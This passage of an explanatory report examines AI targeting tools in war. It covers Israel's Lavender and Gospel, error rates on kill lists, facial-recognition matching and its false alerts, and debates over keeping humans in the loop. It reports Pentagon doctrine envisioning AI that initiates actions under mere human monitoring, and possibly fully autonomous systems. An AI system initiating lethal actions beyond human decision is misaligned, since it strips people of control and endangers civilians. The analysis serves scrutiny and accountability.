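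Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably also uses positive-unlabelled learning. Citing press reports, it says the system's targets include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that Israel attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. When a house is listed because of who lives there, misidentifying that person also puts the wrong house on the list.

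### What "one in ten of 37,000" means

Four of the six officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The Guardian's report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, also attributes the number to four of six officers, so it may not be independent confirmation. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the total "changed all the time".

The error rate reportedly comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and judged the selection correct in about 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without checking the intelligence behind them.

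Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. Even if the rate applied to the whole list, the number could be anywhere from roughly 2,400 to 5,000, because the usual margin of error for a sample of 300 is about 3.4 percentage points either way.

The cut-off matters more, because a sample drawn when it was high reveals little about the people added after officers lowered it. Suppose the list had 20,000 names at the time of the check, of which 10 per cent were wrong. If a lower cut-off then added 17,000 people with weaker matches, and 30 per cent of those were wrong, the full list would contain 7,100 mistakes, almost twice as many as the simple calculation gives. These figures are invented, but the lower cut-off in the launcher example had the same effect.

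It is unclear what the staff counted as correct. +972 Magazine says they checked each person's "affiliation with Hamas", but B. took the result to mean that 10 per cent did not belong to its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so people could be affiliated with it without belonging to the military wing. If the staff counted a police clerk as a correct result, the share of civilians on the list could be well above 10 per cent.

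*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about predicting violent crime, offers a way to judge how demanding the 90 per cent claim is, using the likelihood ratio. This is the share of real cases that a tool flags divided by the share of everyone else that it flags. If 40,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people were fighters, or about 1 in 58, the software would have to flag fighters at about 500 times the rate of civilians for nine in ten flags to be right. If it searched only 600,000 men of fighting age, it would still have to flag fighters at 126 times the rate of civilians.

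The officers' figure could still be right despite these ratios, because Israel has vast amounts of data on Gaza, and existing membership of a group should be easier to detect than the future crimes that the paper considers. But the figure is surprisingly good, and it would be much easier to achieve if any link to Hamas counted as a success.

The 3,700 figure also doesn't estimate how many people died because of a wrong score. Israel didn't necessarily find or attack everyone on the list. The figure leaves out any fighters Lavender missed, and relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on people Lavender had identified correctly.

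The officers also disagree about how long the army used the list in this way. One, called E., said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after only a week or two, mainly to save bombs. Another said that a few weeks into the war, the tracking programs contained everyone Lavender had marked. The approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came after about two weeks, so E.'s timeline would leave little time to act on that approval.

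### The Israeli military's reply

In April 2024 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian it does not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". In the same statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the IDF described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

The IDF (2024) published a longer reply in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. They say it is completely false that the systems select targets autonomously. They describe Lavender as a tool that organises and connects existing data about operatives in Gaza, not a list of confirmed fighters whom the army may attack. According to the IDF, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. They also say that neither Lavender nor the Gospel may be the sole basis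 for a target.

Much of this is compatible with the officers' account, which is evidence of what some staff did rather than of what the military's rules required. People on a list of suspects haven't been confirmed as fighters, and a rule requiring an independent examination doesn't prove that one took place. The officers say the examination shrank to about 20 seconds for junior suspects. The 2026 film *Naza* also relies on soldiers' testimony.

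The April statement is harder to reconcile with the 2023 lecture. In footage that +972 Magazine obtained, the head of data science said that the tool rates people by their similarity to known militants, and that "we rank the results and determine the threshold". He also insisted that people make the decisions. Perhaps the tool in the lecture was not Lavender, or the army had stopped using it by the time of the statement. Otherwise, it is difficult to see how rating people this way differs from trying to predict whether they are terrorists.

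The Jerusalem Post relays a report that senior Israeli officers also argued over the quality of intelligence from AI and whether its recommendations got enough scrutiny. In a Washington Post article that the NZ Herald republished, the IDF maintained that the tools had made the process more accurate and "minimised collateral damage".

In an analysis published in September 2024, after both statements, Human Rights Watch agreed with the IDF that these are not autonomous weapons. But it considered positive-unlabelled learning unfit for identifying lawful targets. It argued that using the software means presuming guilt from associations that may be legal, when the law of war requires militaries to presume that a person is a civilian. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned more generally against replacing the judgements that the law requires with statistical inference.

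This objection is strongest if a high score is enough to make someone a target. If analysts only use the score to decide whose file to read next, a false positive mostly wastes their time. The organisation admits it couldn't document when and where Israel used the tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence, so its analysis is better evidence about the method than about any particular strike.

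### Ahmad Turmus

The Los Angeles Times reports on the killing of Ahmad Turmus, 62, a liaison between the militant group Hezbollah and the residents of Talloosah, a Lebanese village less than three miles from the Israeli border. During the ceasefire that followed the 2024 fighting, he coordinated repair workers and civil defence crews there. On a Monday in February 2026, he was visiting relatives when his phone rang. According to his family, an Israeli officer asked him, "Ahmad, you want to die with those around you or alone?" He said "Alone" and hung up, and Israel killed him that day.

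Israel acknowledged targeting Turmus and said he was working on "military and financial matters" to rebuild Hezbollah's infrastructure. His family said he was a former fighter who had moved to an administrative role as he got older, and the newspaper calls him a noncombatant member of the group.

Most of the explanation of how software might have picked Turmus out comes from an AI specialist, whom the newspaper doesn't name, who worked with defence firms until he raised concerns about Gaza. He said that drones had probably filmed Turmus's face, car and home. They could also have used devices that imitate mobile phone masts to get data from his phone, and could have tracked him even if he changed SIM cards. According to the article, Turmus's family could also have counted against him, since one son, a Hezbollah fighter, died in early 2024 and another was injured when Israel detonated the group's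 pagers.

These are inferences about what such a system could do, and the specialist doesn't claim to have seen Turmus's file. The article refers to "the algorithm that eventually picked him", but later says it is unclear what moved him from surveillance to the kill list. It also names Palantir's Maven as an example of a platform that scores data, but doesn't show that Israel used it against him.

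Israel may not have needed a score to find Turmus. He was a known member of Hezbollah in a small village under constant drone surveillance. His family said he hadn't bothered to change phones because "the Israelis already know me". A retired Lebanese general told the newspaper that Israel had been able to access Lebanon's phone and vehicle records for two decades.

If software did flag him as a member of Hezbollah, it would have been correct. Israel and his family disagree about what he did for the group, and a model trained to recognise members would not show whether he was still taking part in the fighting.

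## Facial recognition: how it matches faces and how armies have used it

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into numbers and compares them with those of stored faces. *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law* (Rosenzweig and Pacholska, 2025) describes it as the least accurate biometric, behind iris scans, fingerprints and gait. But a camera can capture a face from a distance, without the person's cooperation or knowledge. A face also stays with its owner, whereas a fighter's phone can pass to his brother or son, which one Israeli officer said caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

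In a conventional war, soldiers can attack someone in an enemy uniform without knowing his name. Rosenzweig and Pacholska therefore expect armies to use facial recognition mainly to look for particular members of groups that live among civilians.

### From a photograph to a match

The software first finds the face in a photograph or video frame. It locates the eyes, nose and mouth, then usually rotates and crops the image so that every face has the same position and size. A neural network (software that learns from examples) then converts the image into a list of numbers called a faceprint, which is often 512 numbers long.

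Early programs measured features a person could name, such as the distance between the eyes. Most current programs use a neural network to turn each photograph of a face into a list of numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning on its own. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones.

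To compare two faces, a typical program scales each list so that its squares add up to 1. It then multiplies the first number in one list by the first in the other, does the same for every other pair, and adds up the results:

similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂

Suppose the lists had three numbers instead of 512. A stored photograph gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a new one gives (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 + 0, or 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A photograph of someone else gives (0, 0.6, 0.8), which scores 0.48 against the stored one. If the match threshold is 0.7, the software reports that the first two photographs show the same person and rejects the third.

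Raising the threshold reduces false positives but makes the software miss more genuine matches, as it does with launchers and trucks. Rosenzweig and Pacholska describe an experiment in which the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis software. The software wrongly matched 28 members with police photographs of people who had been arrested. Amazon replied that the organisation had set the threshold at 80 per cent, when the company recommended 95 per cent for law enforcement.

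Like a detector's confidence score, the 80 per cent isn't the chance that a match is right. Amazon's reply is partly fair, since a higher threshold would presumably have removed many of the false matches. Rosenzweig and Pacholska know of no public information on what threshold any military requires on the battlefield.

### Checking one face and searching a database

Authentication compares one new face with one stored face, as a phone does when it unlocks for its owner. An army could use it to check whether the man leaving a building is the commander it has been following. Identification compares a new face with every face in a database to find out who the person is, which is what a soldier needs after photographing a stranger at a checkpoint.

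Identification is harder because every extra face in the database adds another chance of a mistake. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. If it compares a passer-by with a list of 1,000 people, the risk of a false match is about one in 1,000. A search of a million faces would produce one false match on average, even if the passer-by isn't in the database.

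Some programs show the closest faces they can find, whatever the score, so they always return somebody. A wanted man's brother is also much more likely than a stranger to set off a false alert, because brothers look alike.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of facial recognition software. In 2018 it reported that the best algorithms failed in about 0.2 per cent of searches of a database of 26.6 million portraits, compared with 4 per cent in 2014. Leading algorithms have since improved. In NIST's one-to-one tests on visa-style photographs, they miss well under 1 per cent of pairs showing the same person, at a threshold that accepts about one in a million pairs showing different people.

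Those results come from good pictures of people facing the camera. NIST also found in 2019 that many algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some ethnic groups as for others. An army that buys software tuned on one population would have to test it again on the people it plans to scan to know how many false alerts to expect.

### Distance, movement and dust

Rosenzweig and Pacholska report that success rates can exceed 99 per cent when both photographs were taken for facial recognition. When one or both show a person in motion or lack a clear background, the error rate can reach 20 per cent or more.

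Distance matters because it leaves fewer pixels for each face. Suppose a drone's video is 1,920 pixels wide and shows a strip of street 4 metres across. A person's eyes are about 6 centimetres apart, or roughly 30 pixels in this video. If the camera zooms out to show 40 metres, only 3 pixels separate the eyes. Enlarging the image doesn't recover detail that the camera never recorded. Software that sharpens faces fills in the missing detail based on what faces usually look like, so the result may resemble the wrong person.

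A man walking across the picture at 1.4 metres per second moves almost 3 centimetres during a 1/50-second exposure, nearly half the distance between his eyes. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but needs more light. Camera angle is a particular problem for aircraft. A drone whose altitude equals its horizontal distance from the man looks down at 45 degrees, so its camera captures a lot of hair and forehead, while the stored photograph probably shows the face from the front. Dust and haze in the air reduce the contrast between features, and dust on the skin can hide them.

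Bad images mostly lower the similarity between two pictures of the same person, so the software misses people it should recognise. They can also make strangers look more alike, because blurring removes the details that distinguish them.

### How many alerts are right?

Suppose an army scans 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are on its list. With good images, the software recognises 90 per cent of the listed people and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. With poor images, it recognises 80 per cent and wrongly flags 1 per cent.

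Suppose also that the army can check each alert against phone data. The listed person's phone is in the right place for 80 per cent of the correct alerts but only 1 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Good images | Poor images |
|---|---|---|
| Listed people flagged | 900 | 800 |
| Other people flagged | 999 | 9,990 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 47% | 7% |
| Listed people left after the phone check | 720 | 640 |
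| Other people left after the phone check | 10 | 100 |
| Share of remaining alerts that are right | 99% | 86% |

As with the launchers, most alerts are wrong because the people the army wants are so rare. Even a false-alert rate of 0.1 per cent produces 999 mistakes among 999,000 people.

The phone check helps, like the launcher crews' signals, only if the two sources rarely make the same mistake. Suppose some false alerts are for brothers of listed men, who look like them and sometimes carry their phones, so that 10 per cent of false alerts pass the phone check instead of 1 per cent. With poor images, 999 wrong people would then remain alongside the 640 right ones, and only 39 per cent of the alerts would be correct. A second analyst looking at the same blurred photograph isn't an independent source either, and neither is another company's software if the blur misleads both programs.

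Scanning fewer people also helps. Suppose the army has good reason to believe that a listed man is one of ten people in a house. Even with the poor images, the software has an 80 per cent chance of flagging him and only about a 9 per cent chance of flagging one of the other nine. If it raises one alert, the alert is very probably right. So the software could be quite useful for confirming what an army has already worked out by other means, even if it is worthless for picking strangers out of a city.

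All these figures count an alert as correct if it identifies someone on the list, even if that person shouldn't be on it.

### Checkpoints, prisoners and the dead

The evidence is strongest for uses that don't involve choosing whom to strike. Rosenzweig and Pacholska trace the first large military use of biometrics to Afghanistan more than two decades ago, where it was meant to protect troops.

In 2023 Amnesty International described Red Wolf, an experimental Israeli system that scans Palestinians' faces at checkpoints in the West Bank city of Hebron. According to The Seattle Times' *Facial recognition powers ‘automated apartheid’ in Israel, report says*, the software shows soldiers a green signal to let the person through, yellow to stop them for questioning or red to arrest them. If it doesn't recognise someone, the soldiers add that person's details to the database. Soldiers also use a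 phone app, Blue Wolf, to photograph people in the street or during house raids and check whether they are wanted.

Amnesty based its account on interviews with former soldiers and Palestinians and its own visits. The army told reporters that it carries out necessary security operations while trying to minimise disruption to Palestinians, and that it couldn't discuss its capabilities, but it didn't dispute that the system exists. Recognition is relatively easy at a Hebron checkpoint because the person stands in front of a camera, and a soldier can ask for identity papers if the result looks wrong.

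The New York Times reported in March 2024 that the Israeli army had tried commercial software in Gaza on harder images, including crowds and drone footage. The Times of Israel's *IDF uploaded millions of photos of Palestinians* relays that the tools were Google Photos and technology from a private Israeli company. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*, the New York Times found that the technology had mistaken civilians for militants and that soldiers had wrongly detained people as a result. In April 2025, the New York Times reported that the systems sometimes had trouble with partly hidden faces, which again led to the arrest and interrogation of civilians.

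A person can be wrongly detained even when the software matches their face correctly. The 2024 report described the case of Mosab Abu Toha, a Palestinian poet whom soldiers detained at a checkpoint in November 2023 and released two days later. Israeli intelligence officials told the newspaper that cameras had identified him and that a program had then found his name on a list of wanted people. On this account, the software recognised the right man and the mistake was in the list, so better face matching would not have prevented his detention.

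The Intercept (2024) asked Google how the army's use of Google Photos to create a "hit list" fit with the company's ban on using the product to cause serious harm. Google's spokesman didn't answer that question. He said the free product groups similar faces so people can label them, and doesn't identify unknown people. This is accurate, but an army can supply the identities itself. If an officer labels ten pictures of a known man, the software may put a new picture of him in the same group, which gives the officer a name for it.

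In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, confirmed that officials were using software from the American company Clearview AI to identify dead Russian soldiers and trace their families. Clearview searches a database of photographs collected from the internet, including Russian social media. Rosenzweig and Pacholska also mention its use on prisoners of war. A false match can still be cruel, because a family may be told that a living son is dead. But there is usually time to check papers, tattoos or DNA, and a prisoner can say who he is.

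These cases show that armies use facial recognition in war and that it has caused innocent people to be detained, but not that anyone has used it to aim a weapon. An error rate that is tolerable for choosing whom to question at a checkpoint would be far too high for choosing whom to hit with a missile, so success at checkpoints does little to justify using the same tool in a strike.

### The 3.5 million photographs

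Citing leaked documents and military sources, the Guardian reported on 16 November 2026 that the Israeli army had uploaded about 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud to analyse them with Rekognition. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* names the department responsible as Rolling Stone, which reportedly keeps a large database of photographs of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Rolling Stone reportedly told Amazon about the upload in early 2024, describing it as part of a facial recognition project. A military source said the army chose Amazon because of the "very large scale" of the collection.

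The collection has more pictures than Gaza has people, so it must include people from elsewhere or several pictures of some people, and probably both. The source of the pictures is less clear. During the war, soldiers routinely photographed displaced Palestinians at checkpoints in Gaza. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the technology compared these photographs with military databases to flag suspected militants. But according to The Times of Israel, the Guardian couldn't establish whether the checkpoint photographs were among those the army uploaded.

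The 3.5 million pictures could have been stored faces, which the army could search to find a name for an unknown face from a video. Or they could have been new pictures from checkpoints, each of which the army could compare with a list of wanted people. The second use is much closer to the example of a million scans, and would produce a great many false alerts unless the threshold for a match was very strict. Rolling Stone's description of the database fits the first use better but doesn't rule out the second.

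Early in the war, the army reportedly used Rekognition to look for the 251 hostages as well as for suspected militants. The two searches call for different thresholds. Someone looking for a hostage might reasonably follow up a weak match, because missing the hostage would be worse than wasting an analyst's time. Searching for suspects requires more caution, but it isn't known whether the army changed the threshold between the two searches.

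Amazon's cloud division said it has no "visibility" into what customers run on its servers. It also said meetings with Israeli soldiers at its Tel Aviv offices were routine customer visits. The Israeli army told the Guardian and the Jerusalem Post that it does not comment on services related to operational needs.

Neither reply denies the upload. The leaked documents are better evidence than an anonymous recollection would be, and they make it fairly likely that the army sent the photographs and intended to run face matching on them. They don't show how accurate the matching was or how many suspects it produced. None of the three accounts of the investigation connects the photographs to a particular strike.

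### Drones that recognise faces

Some states already have drones with facial recognition software for acquiring targets, according to Rosenzweig and Pacholska. In the best-known American purchase, which became public in 2023, the US Air Force paid the software company RealNetworks to adapt its SAFR facial recognition program for small drones. The intended uses included special operations and intelligence gathering.

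A purchase shows that a military was interested and that a company said it could do the work. There is no public evidence that American forces have killed anyone after a drone matched a face. A drone with facial recognition software may be meant for reconnaissance or recognising friendly personnel, and a contract gives little idea of how well the software works in the air.

The same matching software could run on a drone that sends possible matches to its operator or on an autonomous weapon that attacks whenever it finds a match. Rosenzweig and Pacholska think the second case, a weapon with no limits on time or place and no way to abort, is too abstract to tell us much about real armies. They expect facial recognition to remain one of several sources of information that a person considers.

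This is a reasonable description of how militaries have used biometrics so far. It may be a less reliable prediction for small drones under heavy jamming, because a drone that loses contact can't show its operator the match. Such a drone would also be matching faces from above, while moving, and without a second source to confirm the match, which are about the worst conditions possible.

### The hunt for the October 7 attackers

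The reports that come closest to linking face matching with killing concern Israel's campaign against the people who took part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In May 2026 the Greek newspaper To Vima republished a Wall Street Journal article by Dov Lieber about the campaign. A task force called NILI has the job of killing or capturing everyone who planned or joined the attack. Current and former Israeli officials told Lieber that it keeps a list of thousands of names and has crossed off hundreds.

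Many of the attackers filmed themselves and posted the videos. Agents from military intelligence and Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, run the images through facial recognition programs to find names, the officials said. They also search intercepted phone calls and records of which phones connected to which cell towers, and they interrogate detainees. Before they mark a man to be killed, they need at least two pieces of evidence that he took part in crimes during the attack.

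*Israel Stepping Up Campaign to Kill Every Oct. 7 Terrorist* (Fabian, 2026) also reports that Israel built the list by running footage from that day through facial recognition software. There is little reason to doubt the basic claim, though the two journalists may have spoken to some of the same officials. Rosenzweig and Pacholska wrote in January 2025, before these reports appeared, that little was known about the use of facial recognition for targeting. It now seems well supported that face matching helps put people on a list from which Israel chooses whom to kill.

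The rule requiring two pieces of evidence could prevent many mistaken identifications. Suppose agents compare a face from a shaky video with a million stored photographs, and that with images this poor the software wrongly matches strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. The search would return about ten wrong men, plus the right one if the software recognises him. If phone records then show that only one of these men was on the Israeli side of the fence that morning, he is probably the right man.

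The strength of the identification depends on what counts as the second piece of evidence. A record that the man belongs to Hamas is weaker, because several of the eleven might be members. A detainee's statement is weaker still if the interrogator showed him the matched photograph and asked him to confirm the name. Lieber's article doesn't explain how the agents judge whether their sources are independent, or specify whether a face match always counts as one of the two.

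Even a perfect match only establishes who is in the picture. The agents still have to decide what he was doing there and, separately, whether they may lawfully kill him for it long afterwards. Both questions applied to a man who drove a tractor through the fence in 2023. Nearly two years later, Israel killed him in an air strike as he walked along a street in Gaza.

To Vima's article describes several other deaths. Two men filmed holding back the boyfriend of Noa Argamani, a hostage, died in separate air strikes. The article doesn't claim that software recognised them in the video. After killing Ali Sami Mohammad Shakra, a Hamas platoon commander, in April 2026, the army released a picture from October 7 that showed his head sticking out of a car window. The picture shows that the army had an image of his face and considered it incriminating, but the army could have learned his name from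 an informant or a phone. A drone killed Muhammed Issam Hassan al-Habil in February 2026, and the army and Shin Bet said they had learned of his role through interrogations.

No public source appears to show that a face match led to a particular strike. The reporting supports only the claims that the army uses face matching to build the list and that it kills people on the list. Finding those people on the day is a separate task. The officials described watching the friends and relatives of a man in hiding in the hope that they would meet him. Guy Chen, a former Shin Bet official, said you have to know where the target is "at the exact second".

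The campaign is continuing. The Times of Israel's *Israel steps up strikes on Hamas commanders* counts 19 people whom the army said it killed in September 2026 and accused of taking part in the October 7 atrocities or holding hostages, up from eight in April. The army's announcements usually give the accusation but not how the person was identified, so it is unclear how many of these cases, if any, involved face matching.

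Outsiders have also tried this kind of matching. In May 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), an American think tank, published an attempt to identify a gunman in an Associated Press photograph of the abduction of Shani Louk's body. Its researchers put the photograph into Lenso.ai, an image search engine, which returned an Airwars page about a strike in Jabalia, northern Gaza, that killed Mustafa Shaheen and members of his family on 10 October 2023. They then used Rekognition to compare the gunman's face with Shaheen's picture on that page, and got a similarity score of 99.9 per cent.

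The first step was identification and the second was closer to authentication. The high score in the second step adds less evidence than it appears to, because Lenso.ai had already picked Shaheen's picture from a huge collection for its resemblance to the gunman, and another program could be expected to find them similar too. The date of his death is more independent evidence. An Israeli television channel had reported that air strikes killed the suspect within days of the abduction, and Shaheen died three days after it. The think tank concludes that Shaheen is "likely" the gunman's real name, which seems about right.

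The army never publicly named the suspect. Even if Shaheen was the man in the photograph, it is unclear whether Israel recognised him from it, traced his phone, or bombed the house for some other reason.

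## The case that commanders still decide and AI helps them

Officials who defend AI in targeting usually say that software reads the data because people are slow and miss things, but that a person still gives every order to strike and is already bound by law. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command made this case in a video on 11 March 2026, by which time his forces had hit more than 5,500 targets in Iran. In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he says AI cuts hours or days of work to seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He didn't name the tools. In April he told reporters that people are "always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

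The Israeli military argues much the same about the Gospel and Lavender, and Palantir's Shyam Sankar says that AI isn't picking the targets. American politicians also say that humans should make these decisions. Good Morning America (2026) reports that President Trump told Time magazine he wouldn't allow AI to make lethal decisions. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) quotes Vice President Vance as saying that such decisions "must be made by humans and not machines", and asks Congress to write that principle into law.

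### Reading more than people can

Lyngaas reports that retired general Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, said the pace of US operations in Afghanistan depended partly on how fast people could gather and analyse data. In Israel, analysts used to find about 50 targets a year, while the Gospel produced up to 100 a day, according to the Belgian research institute GRIP (2025).

Reading more reports can also improve a decision. Suppose the staff hold 200 reports on a building, and one of them mentions that a family moved in last week. An analyst with time to read 40 of them, picked at random, has a one in five chance of seeing it. Software can search all 200. A commander who learns about the family is better informed and still makes the decision. The IDF claim this kind of benefit, saying their tools make analysis "less prone to errors". A closely related claim is that AI reduces civilian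 deaths.

But the benefit depends on what the software looks for. The IDF describe the Gospel as pointing analysts to objects with "greater potential of a military affiliation". A tool built to do that might collect every report of fighters entering the building and rank the one about the family last. Someone would also have to build a search for signs that a target is civilian. Some targeting experts hope for this, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. One idea is to check targets automatically against public sites such as Google Maps and alert a person to anything odd.

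When AI nominates targets faster, people also have more to check. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reasonably argues that Israel's tools could be a useful start if enough analysts examined each of the Gospel's locations and each of the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked. At two hours per person, the Lavender list alone would take 74,000 hours, or 37 days for 200 analysts working ten hours a day, which a large intelligence service could manage. At the 20 seconds per person that some officers described, 21 analysts working the same hours could finish the list in a day.

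### A person behind every order

The IDF's rules require an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander to review an AI suggestion before a strike. If this works as described, a bad suggestion has to get past all three. The review offers less protection if the officer and the commander see only the analyst's summary, because they can then check his reasoning but not his evidence. The rules also require the staff to assess the expected civilian harm separately for each strike, and forbid approving strikes by category.

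NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel* quotes an earlier IDF statement about the Gospel that sounds rather different. It describes "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", with the goal of a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A complete match would be a sign that the software is accurate if the analyst works without seeing the recommendation, but it could come from automation bias if he sees it first.

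Sir David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, defended the software but not the campaign. He told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong in Gaza, it was "because human beings have the wrong rules", not because machines were malfunctioning. Sylvia (2025) agrees that human choices matter a great deal, since a low threshold for identifying targets could make a campaign "effectively indiscriminate", but concludes that Israel uses AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it. Both point out that Israel has given outsiders no access to the systems, so neither can check how much of the trouble comes from the rules and how much from the software.

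US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's assurance that humans make targeting decisions became less definite when a senator pressed him on it. On 30 April 2026, he dismissed the idea of AI without a human in the loop as "a classic Anthropic talking point", according to the transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Senator Jacky Rosen then asked whether there would always be a person in the loop for lethal targeting decisions. Hegseth answered, "We follow the law, and humans make decisions," and when she repeated the question, he said, "It is how we operate." When the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, suggested that the answer was yes, Hegseth replied, "The answer is we follow the law, absolutely."

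Hegseth then said that AI "is not making lethal decisions", which is clear enough about the present. His answer "we follow the law" promises less about the future than a yes would have, because the law of war doesn't explicitly require a person at any particular step. He may have been avoiding a commitment in a hostile exchange.

The Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine that same month without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and its report in The Straits Times quotes a new chapter on the future that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under current practice, a person initiates the action, so no strike happens if the operator is distracted. If AI initiated strikes and a person only monitored them, a strike might go ahead because the operator was distracted. The quoted phrase might also cover harmless actions, such as pointing a camera.

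The chapter also suggests that faster wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere the doctrine warns about over-reliance on AI and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders keep control of every decision, according to Haqqin.az's Russian-language *У Пентагона новая доктрина*. This is compatible with the new chapter, but Cooper's "always" then describes a policy that a later commander could change.

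### The law that already applies

A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the operator and those above him in the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June presidential memorandum, the White House similarly promises to preserve "clear lines of accountability". Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators applying the law after a mistake would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including the output of any AI system.

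Some lawmakers doubt that this is enough. When an official told senators that every system must comply with the law of armed conflict, Senator Mark Kelly answered that he wasn't sure the law had dealt with the issue, according to an exchange his office published. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify which levels are appropriate. The directive was written for weapons, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee wants to extend it to mission planning and target selection, which suggests that the committee's members think the present rules leave a gap. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Trump ordered an update of the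 directive by early September 2026.

The Senate committee's version is closer to the official case. It emphasises human judgement and ultimate human responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

### Rosenzweig and Pacholska on facial recognition

Rosenzweig and Pacholska, two researchers at the University of Haifa, make the most careful legal argument that existing law is enough, focusing on facial recognition. They begin by separating law from ethics. In their view, the law of war already balances humanitarian concerns against military need and is neutral between technologies. They argue that armies can misuse almost any equipment, so the possibility of misuse doesn't make facial recognition unlawful.

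Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, includes a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Rosenzweig and Pacholska call this an obligation of means, not of result. A commander may therefore have obeyed the rule if he checked every available source but still killed the wrong man, and may have broken it if he ignored an obvious check, even if he killed the right one.

Lastly, they expect a face match to add to other intelligence in most cases, not to replace it. If an army already has evidence that a man is a fighter, matching his face gives it one more reason to think it has found him. It may also spare soldiers from getting close enough to recognise him. On this view, the software helps the commander meet the duty to verify.

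Unlike the officials, Rosenzweig and Pacholska don't think that a human order makes a strike lawful. They compare two operations against people who are lawful targets, assuming that the need is urgent, that the attack would not cause excessive harm to others and that nothing short of killing would work. In one, a drone matches the target's face and the commander of an elite unit gives the order to attack. In the other, an armed drone matches the face of a woman alone in a secluded place and kills her without further instructions. They see no legal difference between the two if the unit in the first operation acts at once on the match, with no other confirmation. A human order adds protection only if it involves a further check.

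For now, they consider a human check the main safeguard against false matches, and probably the only one. But they note that soldiers get tired, and they see no logical reason to keep the human check if software one day outperforms people in field conditions.

They put human performance at 97.53 per cent, and suggest that a match on good images with a "confirmation rate" above this may need no further check, especially if time is short. This is the weakest step in their reasoning. The figure is the same as the human score on a well-known test in which people judged whether two cropped news photographs showed the same person, as half the pairs did. A soldier reviewing a match has a harder task, because the software has already picked out somebody who resembles the target. It is also unclear whether the confirmation rate means the software's accuracy in tests or only its score for that particular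 match.

### Combatants and civilians who take part in the fighting

Rosenzweig and Pacholska examine two uses of facial recognition. The first is the targeted killing of a combatant, which means deliberately killing a specific person who is not in custody. The army already knows whom it wants to kill, so the software only has to confirm that a face is his.

The second is the targeted killing of a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities. Here they expect armies to use identification, which is more prone to false alerts. The law is also less settled. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, a civilian who occasionally fights loses protection from attack only during the hostile act and on the way to and from it. Someone with a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting fighting role in an armed group, can be attacked at other times too. Critics dispute parts of the guidance, but Rosenzweig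 and Pacholska say the prevailing view now treats members of organised armed groups much like soldiers.

Facial recognition can help identify lawful targets among members of an armed group, but not among civilians who fight only occasionally. Suppose a farmer plants a bomb on Monday and is back in his field on Tuesday, with no plans to do it again and no role in an armed group. Even if a drone matches his face perfectly on Tuesday, he has regained his protection from attack.

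The two researchers concede that armies that keep lists of faces may attack people who once fought but no longer pose a threat. Killing them as punishment would violate the law of war. This concern applies to Israel's hunt for the October 7 attackers. A current member of Hamas's military wing may be a lawful target because of his role, but on this reasoning, a man who crossed the fence that day and belongs to no armed group would not be one merely because a video shows his face.

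Rosenzweig and Pacholska also accept that relying on overly unreliable software could breach a duty of care. A mistaken attack on a civilian might then count as indiscriminate, and as an arbitrary killing under human rights law. They think the main legal risk arises earlier, when armies collect and process people's data. The law of war hardly regulates this, apart from a duty to review new weapons. Human rights law protects privacy, but they argue that it may not apply during active fighting in territory the attacker doesn't control. So the law they consider sufficient for strikes gives much less protection to the thousands of people who are never attacked but whose faces an army stores.

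### How much checking is enough?

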